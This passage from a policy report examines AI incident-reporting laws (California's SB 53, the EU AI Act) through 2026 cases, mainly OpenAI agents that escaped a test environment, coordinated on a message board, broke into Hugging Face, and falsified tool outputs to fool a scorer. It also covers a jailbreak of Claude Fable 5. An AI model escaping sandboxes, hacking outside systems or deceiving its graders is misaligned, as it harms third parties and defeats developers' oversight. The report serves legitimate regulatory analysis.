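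The office must review every incident report from a developer and may review those from the public. The office or the Attorney General may then send an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients does not include other states, foreign governments or a company whose network a model has attacked.

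California's public records law does not apply to the reports, so journalists cannot obtain them through a records request. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. An incident reviewed just after one report is finished could be left out until the next, almost a year later. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it also stops outside experts from checking a company's explanation while the model is still in use.

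The reporting section gives the office no power to inspect a model, demand logs or order a developer to stop using the model. In an emergency, the office would probably help most by alerting a body with stronger powers, probably a federal one. The statute permits the office to do this but doesn't require it.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, on a large developer that fails to report an incident, withholds a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement or fails to follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but this penalty does not apply to them. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that reports on time and then changes nothing has complied with the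 reporting duty, so to penalize it the Attorney General would have to show that it broke another part of the law.

### The European Commission's powers and their use

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers of general-purpose models had a year's grace before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now ask for documents and other information, by simple request or formal decision, and can obtain access to a model and evaluate it. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that it can also restrict a model's availability and fine its provider. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

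Under Article 52, the Commission may also designate a model as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel. The heavier duties then apply even if the provider never notified anyone. The provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons. Designation does not take a model off the market, so its effect depends on how quickly the provider carries out these duties.

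By early November 2026, the Commission had publicly used only its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.

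The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring after Virkkunen met the scientific experts on 9 October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still described investigations as a step the Commission could take later. On 6 November, the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture. Hardwareluxx had earlier noted that the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no sanction.

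The November questions came 96 days after the Commission's powers began, long enough for a measure that doubles every 89 days to grow 2.1-fold. The start was slow partly because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model under test, and a fine based on a mistaken reading would probably not survive a court challenge. The Commission also has few people for the work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. They can ask every large developer for documents, but testing several frontier models at once, with the elicitation this requires, would be far harder.

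### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce used export controls to act within about a day of a warning. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners, but it has stronger safeguards against misuse. On Thursday night, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around those safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

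The directive, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models without a licence, wherever that person was, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require a complete shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer. Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day.

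Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

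Both grounds can be challenged. The second concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. Both also apply only if access to a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code, and that Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. A customer sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

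No statutory incident report could have produced this result so quickly. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days just to notify the Office of Emergency Services, and a method of bypassing safeguards that has harmed nobody is probably not a critical safety incident under the law. The warning came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and has invested in the company. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand, according to a source close to the company, and the government had not objected.

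Commerce acted before there was agreement on how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report through Anthropic, told Axios that the response seemed out of line with the research. But Fortune (2026) reports that officials heard Anthropic's argument on the day and still believed that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, and the government gave no details in its letter, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

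The order closed the flaw about a day after Amazon's call, but it also deprived a very large number of people of a useful product for more than two weeks, even though the flaw may have been minor. An AI statute could reduce the danger of a mistaken order by allowing a short emergency suspension that lapses unless officials publish their reasons and the developer gets a hearing within a few days. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

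The order also did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using either model, so the company could have continued much of its internal work. A suspension law would need to close this gap.

Commerce secured a kind of reporting duty when it ended the controls. Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, and to disclose malicious activity involving either model. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Commerce kept the right to require licences again if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The threat of losing a main product worldwide is a much stronger reason to report than a $1 million fine, but it applies to only one company, under terms that officials negotiated privately.

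### Shorter windows and two-stage reports

For the hypothetical company that tests its models every 90 days, reporting took 15 of the average 104 days between emergence and effective action. A 72-hour reporting window would cut the average to 92 days, and growth over that time, at the 89-day doubling rate, would fall from 2.25-fold to 2.05-fold. If the company has a twofold safety buffer, its chance of responding in time would rise from one in three to 47%. Testing every 45 days while keeping the 15-day window would raise the chance to two in three. A shorter window helps, but more frequent testing helps more, and once reporting takes only three days, faster reporting can save at most three more.

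Very short deadlines have drawbacks. The people who understand an incident best are often busy trying to stop it, and what they believe on the first day may be wrong. Officials would also receive more reports of events that turn out to be harmless. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) propose varying the speed and detail of reports. Developers would still have to contact police or other authorities quickly about a small number of severe incidents. If a quick report would interfere with containing an incident, the developer would send only a simple notice, then a fuller account once the incident was over or when officials asked for it. Many other incidents, including ones like the attack on Hugging Face,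 could have later deadlines. They would also give agencies powers to investigate, because officials often won't know which details they need until after an incident.

SB 53 already requires little more than a simple notice, yet it allows 15 days to send it and never requires a second report. A company could write down the four required items in an afternoon, so a 72-hour deadline for them would add little burden. The Code provides for both an initial report and later ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a developer may leave facts out of its first report if it records that they are missing. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident.

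Slower deadlines suit incidents that have ended and whose cause the developer understands. They are riskier when an incident reveals an ability the developer did not know about, because the same model may still be running elsewhere in the company. The developer may not know on the first day which kind of incident has occurred. A law could therefore require a short initial notice for every reportable incident, stating whether the model is still in use, and let officials decide which cases need a full report quickly.

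Regulators of nuclear power and cybersecurity have long required reports in stages. A US nuclear power plant that declares an emergency must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour. Less serious events must be reported within four or eight hours, and many events require a detailed written report within 60 days of discovery. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy and banking, requires organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that.

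The cybersecurity rule has the same weakness as the AI rules because its deadline starts running only when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. Nuclear regulators depend less on the operator to discover an incident because, as Kwon and Casper point out, they have inspectors at the plant with real-time access to monitoring data. The commission can also order a plant to shut down, so it can act on an hour's notice. If a frontier developer notified California within an hour, the Office of Emergency Services would still have to find someone else to act on the notice.

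SB 53 gives the office no deadline for reviewing a report, and Article 52 gives the Commission none for designating a model. A statute could require officials to respond to each notice within a week by closing the case, asking for the logs or referring the case to a body that can restrict the model. California would first have to give some body the power to restrict models.

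## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of the reporting laws

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and the California office that receives incident reports judged that the state's law did not require a report. The attack is a good test of the reporting laws because OpenAI and outside investigators have published much of the timeline, including what OpenAI noticed beforehand.

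### The Hugging Face attack by date

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent it. Agents built on two of the models got out of their isolated test environment, exchanged information on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face to look for ways to cheat on the test. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

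OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May and their first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed both in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, an internal software service failed under the load from the agents. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and resumed its tests. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet.

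The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

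If the attack had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. OpenAI told the public about the attack two weeks before that date. Most of the delay was the 50 days or more between the internal team's observation in late May and the day OpenAI recognised that its agents were involved in the attack. A capability measure that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of about 1.5 in 50 days.

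If the law had covered escapes from a test environment, an earlier report could have reached the state before the attack. The team made its observation by 31 May at the latest, so a 15-day deadline would have expired by 15 June, at least 26 days before agents entered Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline counted from the 27 June alert would have expired on 12 July, the second day of the attack. New York's 72-hour deadline, counted from the same alert, would have expired on 30 June.

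These dates depend on whose knowledge counts as the company's. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in use weeks before. If a company discovers an incident when any responsible employee sees it, OpenAI's reporting period would have started in May, but if discovery requires the people in charge to understand what has happened, it would have started on 20 July. SB 53 does not settle which reading applies, and the second would give companies more time to report if their teams don't share information.

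Officials might not have done much with a report in June. OpenAI's own staff had better information on 27 June and let the evaluation run. OpenAI acknowledges with hindsight that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but an emergency office could easily have seen a short notice about agents leaving each other messages as trivial.

### The outside investigation and its limits

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published a separate investigation the same day. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. They took no payment. Except where they noted it,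 OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

The terms of the investigation excluded most of what a regulator would want to know. In a summary of the work, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agreed scope did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and repairs. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, so the investigators could not examine the observations in May or the decision of 27 June. They also did not see OpenAI's report before its publication.

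Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, advised OpenAI on its investigation, but the public account of what the company knew and when still comes mainly from OpenAI. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery depends on those facts. The investigators could study the agents' actions much more freely than the staff's response to them.

### Whether the attack was a critical safety incident

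In July, Arnold and Llerena compared the attack with the definition that California, New York and Illinois share, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The reporting duty applies to incidents involving any frontier model, released or not, so the main model was not exempt for being unreleased.

Three of the four categories require actual harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so neither category fits, even if the escape was a loss of control in the ordinary sense. The third covers a catastrophic risk that has materialised. An unsupervised cyberattack can qualify, and stolen data could count towards the law's $1 billion damage threshold because property includes intangible property. But there is no sign that the damage came close to that amount.

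The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer. An incident qualifies only if the model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and catastrophic risk is materially increased.

**Deception.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Greenblatt's summary, agents tried to make their cheating look legitimate, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that an agent had deliberately falsified. But the falsified outputs were all tests that a reader could easily spot, and the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer.

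OpenAI could argue that fooling a scorer is ordinary cheating and does not impair the company's monitoring. California could reply that the scorer and the transcripts belong to OpenAI, which relies on them to learn what its models can do. The statute's test is whether a model used deceptive techniques against its developer. It does not require a motive to deceive a person or a minimum number of cases. This condition looks easier to meet on the August evidence than it did in July.

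KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's text supports them. The exclusion covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets in a closed environment. The exclusion better fits another case KQED describes, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Claude Mythos to break out of an isolated system. The earliest activity in OpenAI's case also occurred during training, which the exclusion does not mention.

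Arnold and Llerena consider **increased catastrophic risk** the hardest condition to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, which falls far short of an event that kills 50 people. They also point out that most capability improvements increase what a model could do in the worst case, so almost everything would qualify if greater capability alone were enough.

OpenAI's own statements strengthen the opposite case. OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its announcement of 21 July, and in August called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. A developer that learns its models can attack a well-defended company unprompted should probably raise its estimate of the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. Whether the increase is "material" is a matter of judgement, and the statute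 gives no baseline for measuring it.

An incident must meet all three conditions to be reportable, so the category is narrower than any one condition suggests. If each condition had an independent 60% chance of being met, the chance of a reportable incident would be about 22%. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need the details of an incident to decide whether it involved deception or raised the risk, but the law requires those details only after the developer has decided that it did.

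California's officials took the narrow view. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow testified 16 days before the August reports appeared, so he could not have relied on their published evidence about deception. His statement does not bind a court, and the Attorney General, not his office, enforces the law.

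Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, went further and said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because a company that stays silent may have had no incident, had one it was not required to report, or ignored the law.

Authorities had other ways to learn about the attack. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in late August, and attorneys general in other states asked OpenAI to preserve documents. By September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation. A subpoena can obtain logs and internal messages that SB 53's short incident report does not include, but by the time it is issued, the attack is already public.

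### How the definition narrowed in 2025

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would probably have covered the attack. The table compares that version's incident categories, as listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), with those in the enacted law, as reproduced by AGORA.

| Incident | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft | Reportable without any harm | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
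| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | Reportable | Reportable if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |

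Hugging Face had to investigate a break-in and lost control of private data, which a state could reasonably treat as damage to property rights. OpenAI might have disputed whether the escape was a loss of control, but it could not have relied on the absence of injuries. The July wording on deception also lacked the condition about catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought was the hardest to satisfy.

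Legislators made the changes in amendments of 5 September 2025. Six days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis that the amendments narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made the summaries of risk from internal use confidential.

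Legislators removed property damage from the loss-of-control category, so a model that escaped its developer's control and caused $900 million of damage without injuring anyone would not be reportable as either a loss of control or a catastrophic harm. There was a case for narrowing the July wording, because it might have covered a coding agent that ignored its instructions and deleted a customer's files, and an emergency office does not need a report of every such mistake. But legislators could have excluded small cases by setting a minimum loss.

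The enacted law's findings suggest that the legislature had deployed products in mind. One finding describes incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. A harm requirement makes more sense for a product that customers already use than for a model under test. A model under test can show a dangerous ability well before it injures anyone, when a warning would be most useful.

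### Other incidents and the dates of disclosure

After OpenAI's announcement, more incidents came to light at OpenAI and other developers. A blank cell in the table means that the date is not publicly established.

| Event | Developer's awareness | Notice to the victim or government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter the systems of three organisations, from April | July, in a review of past tests | | 30 July |
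| Agents hijack a German website, May | | | September, by Reuters |
| Google's incident, May | | | Confirmed about 19 September |
| Incident involving a Medicare portal, 18 June | August | 10 September | |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Warning signs from late May; own role recognised on 20 July | Hugging Face by 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Unreleased OpenAI model escapes its test environment and posts to GitHub | | | 20 July |
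| Meta's models hack outside systems during testing | | | By 26 August |

Hugging Face detected the attack on itself, and the public learned of it within five days of its start. Disclosure took much longer in the other cases that can be dated. Anthropic disclosed its breaches 91 to 120 days after the earliest one, depending on when in April it happened. Google confirmed its case 111 to 141 days after the event. If capability doubles every 89 days, it grows by a factor of 2.4 to 3 over a delay as long as Google's.

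Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities. The government received notice of the incident involving the Medicare portal on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, which was long enough for capability to almost double. The developer learned of the incident only in August, so a deadline based on discovery could not have started until at least 44 days after the incident. The notice came 10 to 40 days after the developer found out. If a 15-day deadline had applied, the developer might have met it or missed it by more than three weeks, depending on the day in August it learned of the incident.

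Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the German website incident, which Reuters linked to OpenAI. The public therefore depended on a company's willingness to speak or on a journalist's source. Arnold and Llerena note that companies volunteering information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

The table is also biased because it includes only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. In July, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not prove they had had no similar incidents. Meta disclosed one within weeks. Google's had already happened before KQED's warning, but the company did not confirm it until September. Incidents that remain secret have longer delays by definition, so the typical lag is probably longer than the table shows.

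The New York and Illinois laws would not have done better, because they use California's definition, and a shorter deadline doesn't help when an event falls outside it. The EU's Code of Practice is broader, because a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if no one is injured. However, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

### Whether the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack

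In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill would have required developers to put safety protocols in place before training a frontier model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and submit their risk assessments and safeguards to outside auditors. It would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

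Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack because the bill could have applied in several ways. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, argued that California could already have been setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to prevent losses of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have put state AI policy about two years ahead.

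Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Newsom, replied that the question ignored SB 53, which the governor signed in 2025 and which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In July, before the details of the warning signs were public, Wiener himself had defended SB 53 to KQED as a strong law but said more work remained.

Wiener's claim is plausible if it means that SB 1047 would have placed duties on OpenAI before the attack. The protocols it required would have applied from the start of training, and the first warning signs appeared during training. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had monitoring, a security team and a safety framework, and it still failed to connect what different employees had seen. An auditor who visited once a year might have found weaknesses in the test environment, but would have needed luck to be there between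 late May and 11 July. The ban on unreasonable risk would also have been hard to apply, because someone would have had to show that the model threatened catastrophic harm before it had caused much harm.

Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret it. Khanna prefers a federal institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, which he considers the cause of the incident. Part of OpenAI's analysis supports this view. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by unauthorised means, and that this may have encouraged the behaviour. A federal institute could act on such findings nationwide, but Congress had not created one by the time of the attack.

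Gallegos's reply is weaker than it sounds on the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to carry out an annual review, but the department has to make recommendations only on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations that accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of California's, and the reporting section gives it no power to add new kinds of incident. Changing the definition would therefore take a new act of the legislature. Arnold and Llerena hope to avoid this in future by giving agencies a limited power to refine the rules.

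### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for AI companies to be required to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defines these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

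The word "could" would fix the main defect that the Hugging Face case exposed, because the duty to report would no longer depend on someone being injured. The proposal would clearly cover that attack and probably Anthropic's three breaches. It is less clear whether it would cover the warning signs OpenAI's team saw in late May, when agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission. A company could argue either way about whether such conduct "could" compromise a third party.

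The proposal's definition of an incident also requires both a breach of security and a threat to confidential information. It might therefore exclude agents that took over a website and altered it without reading private data. The agents that entered OpenAI's own systems in July could read 956 stored secrets there, Axios reports, but they might also fall outside the definition because OpenAI is not a third party. The request for stronger internal cybersecurity does address that danger.

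A duty to monitor also does not by itself require a company to report what it finds. Monitoring alone would have helped California little in June 2026, since OpenAI was already monitoring its agents and had received an alert. The wording Engadget quotes does not specify a report, a recipient or a deadline. If legislators added potential serious incidents to the existing list of critical safety incidents, the 15-day rule would apply to them. Otherwise, companies might detect more incidents without reporting them.

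OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it, so its request attracted some suspicion. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, argues that costly monitoring could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors. He also accepts that the protections may be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often can't absorb compliance costs.

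The objection depends on which companies the amendment would cover. If monitoring became one of the duties that SB 53 reserves for large developers, few start-ups would have to pay for it. If the duty applied to every frontier developer, a new company with one very large model and little revenue would pay about as much as OpenAI.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Calvin welcomed the substance of the request because he thought policymakers were still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release, and that it helped for them to hear this from OpenAI.

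Arnold and Llerena would go further than OpenAI and make reporting depend on how much an incident is likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks. Reportable events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. The activity that OpenAI's team saw in late May would probably have qualified as a security failure, whether or not it had harmed any outsider. Such a broad rule would produce many reports of minor events, which is tolerable only if each report is short and officials have the staff to recognise the few that matter. OpenAI's own staff misjudged the alert on 27 June, so a state office reading a brief summary would need the power to request more information.

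## Triggers that fire before the capability is measured

California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, mainly because most of its incident categories apply only after someone suffers harm. A duty that begins earlier needs a trigger that exists before anyone measures a dangerous ability, such as the computing power a company plans to use, a forecast, a sign that AI is speeding up AI research, or a rule that applies to every frontier model all the time. All of these are weaker evidence of danger than a test result, so a law that relies on them will sometimes burden a company unnecessarily.

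### Notice of a planned training run

The EU already has a trigger that can fire before a model exists. If a general-purpose model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, the AI Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 52, as the European Commission reproduces it, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or it "becomes known that it will be met". *Recital 112*, a passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that a company can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, because training takes a lot of planning and the company sets aside the computing power in advance.

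Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) bring the duty forward again. Companies plan a run before they start it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. One way is to multiply the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak operations per second, and the share of that peak the company expects to achieve.

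Suppose a company plans to use 5,000 chips for 90 days from 1 March. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and will run at 40% of that speed. Together they will perform about 1.7 × 10^23 operations a day and 1.6 × 10^25 over the whole run. The company finishes this estimate on 20 January.

| Date | Event | Days before training ends |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Company learns that the run will pass 10^25 operations | 130 |
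| 3 February | Last day to notify the Commission | 116 |
| 1 March | Training starts | 90 |
| 27 April | Running total passes 10^25 operations | 33 |
| 30 May | Training ends | 0 |

If a dangerous ability emerges on 30 May, the duty to notify began 130 days earlier, so the lag is negative. Had the two weeks started only when the running total passed the threshold, the company could have waited until 11 May. The "becomes known" wording therefore gives officials 97 more days' notice. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk start later, when the model meets the threshold (here, 27 April), according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that plans to use the model only internally might dispute all these dates, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such models.

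With this trigger, nobody has to wait for a test or work to elicit the capability. It also removes most of the developer's judgement, since the company has to do a calculation that it already needs to plan the run. The Commission allows the estimate to be off by 30%. A company that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 operations does not have to notify the Commission yet, even though the run might use almost 1.2 × 10^25. It must keep tracking the total.

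A company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but existing or planned safeguards do not count in its favor. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, so it gains nothing by prolonging the dispute.

The notice contains little beyond the number of operations, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the company estimated it. Officials learn that a large model is coming and can prepare to test it, but they don't learn what it will be able to do.

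### What the count of operations misses

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the efficiency of algorithms has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 4 × 10^25 operations to train in January 2024 would have needed only 10^25 in September 2026. The 16-month figure is old, and recent progress may be faster. A fixed compute threshold would miss the efficient new model and still cover older, weaker ones.

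California's higher threshold has already missed models that worried officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the threshold did not cover the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A later model can also be better with less training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. Developers can improve a model through post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the first long training run) and by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it.

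The Commission's method of counting deals with the first of these gains better than the second. It includes fine-tuning and the computation a company uses to create private training data. If a model writes 100 examples and the company keeps the best 10, the company must count the computation used to produce all 100. But the total covers only computation used before deployment, so it leaves out what customers use. That omission is serious for hacking, because AISI found that models can complete much longer hacking tasks when they have more computation.

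Distillation, in which a company trains a small model on the output of a larger one, creates another gap. The company doesn't have to count the operations that trained the larger model toward the small model's total. Suppose it trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 operations and then uses 5 × 10^24 to distil a small one that keeps most of the large model's ability. The small model falls below the threshold, so the company doesn't have to give separate notice of it.

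The Commission can change the threshold, add benchmarks to it, or designate a model below it. But someone must notice what a model can do before the Commission can designate it, which brings back the delay that the compute trigger avoids. Compute is a good reason to notify an authority about a model, because a mistaken notice costs little, but a poor reason to impose an expensive safeguard.

### Forecasts of capability

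A law could impose duties when a forecast predicts that a planned model will reach a dangerous level of capability. Developers often train small models first, measure how performance rises with computing power, and extend the curve to the large model they are planning. The Commission already accepts such forecasts from companies that want to show that a planned model will not be among the most advanced.

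Suppose a company's best model completes 5-hour tasks on 1 January, and its framework sets a threshold at 20 hours. The company must begin preparing safeguards once it expects to reach the threshold within 180 days. Task length must double twice to reach the threshold. If it doubles every four months, that will take 244 days, so the company's duty starts on 6 March. If it doubles every 89 days, that will take 178 days, so the company must start at once. The safeguards could then be ready when the model is finished, whereas an ordinary capability trigger would fire only after someone had tested the finished model.

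In this example, the choice of growth rate moves the starting date by two months, and the company would usually make that choice. A legislature could require it to use the fastest rate consistent with its data, but this would lead to more needless preparation. Errors in the underlying tests also carry over into the forecast. If poor elicitation made the 5-hour figure too low, the company will reach the threshold sooner than it expects. A curve drawn from small models may also not predict an ability that appears suddenly.

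In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for predicting much broader advances in AI. They found that trends in computing power and the regular relation between scale and performance have some predictive value. But few forecasts in the field have known outcomes, so nobody can say how accurate the methods are. People with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

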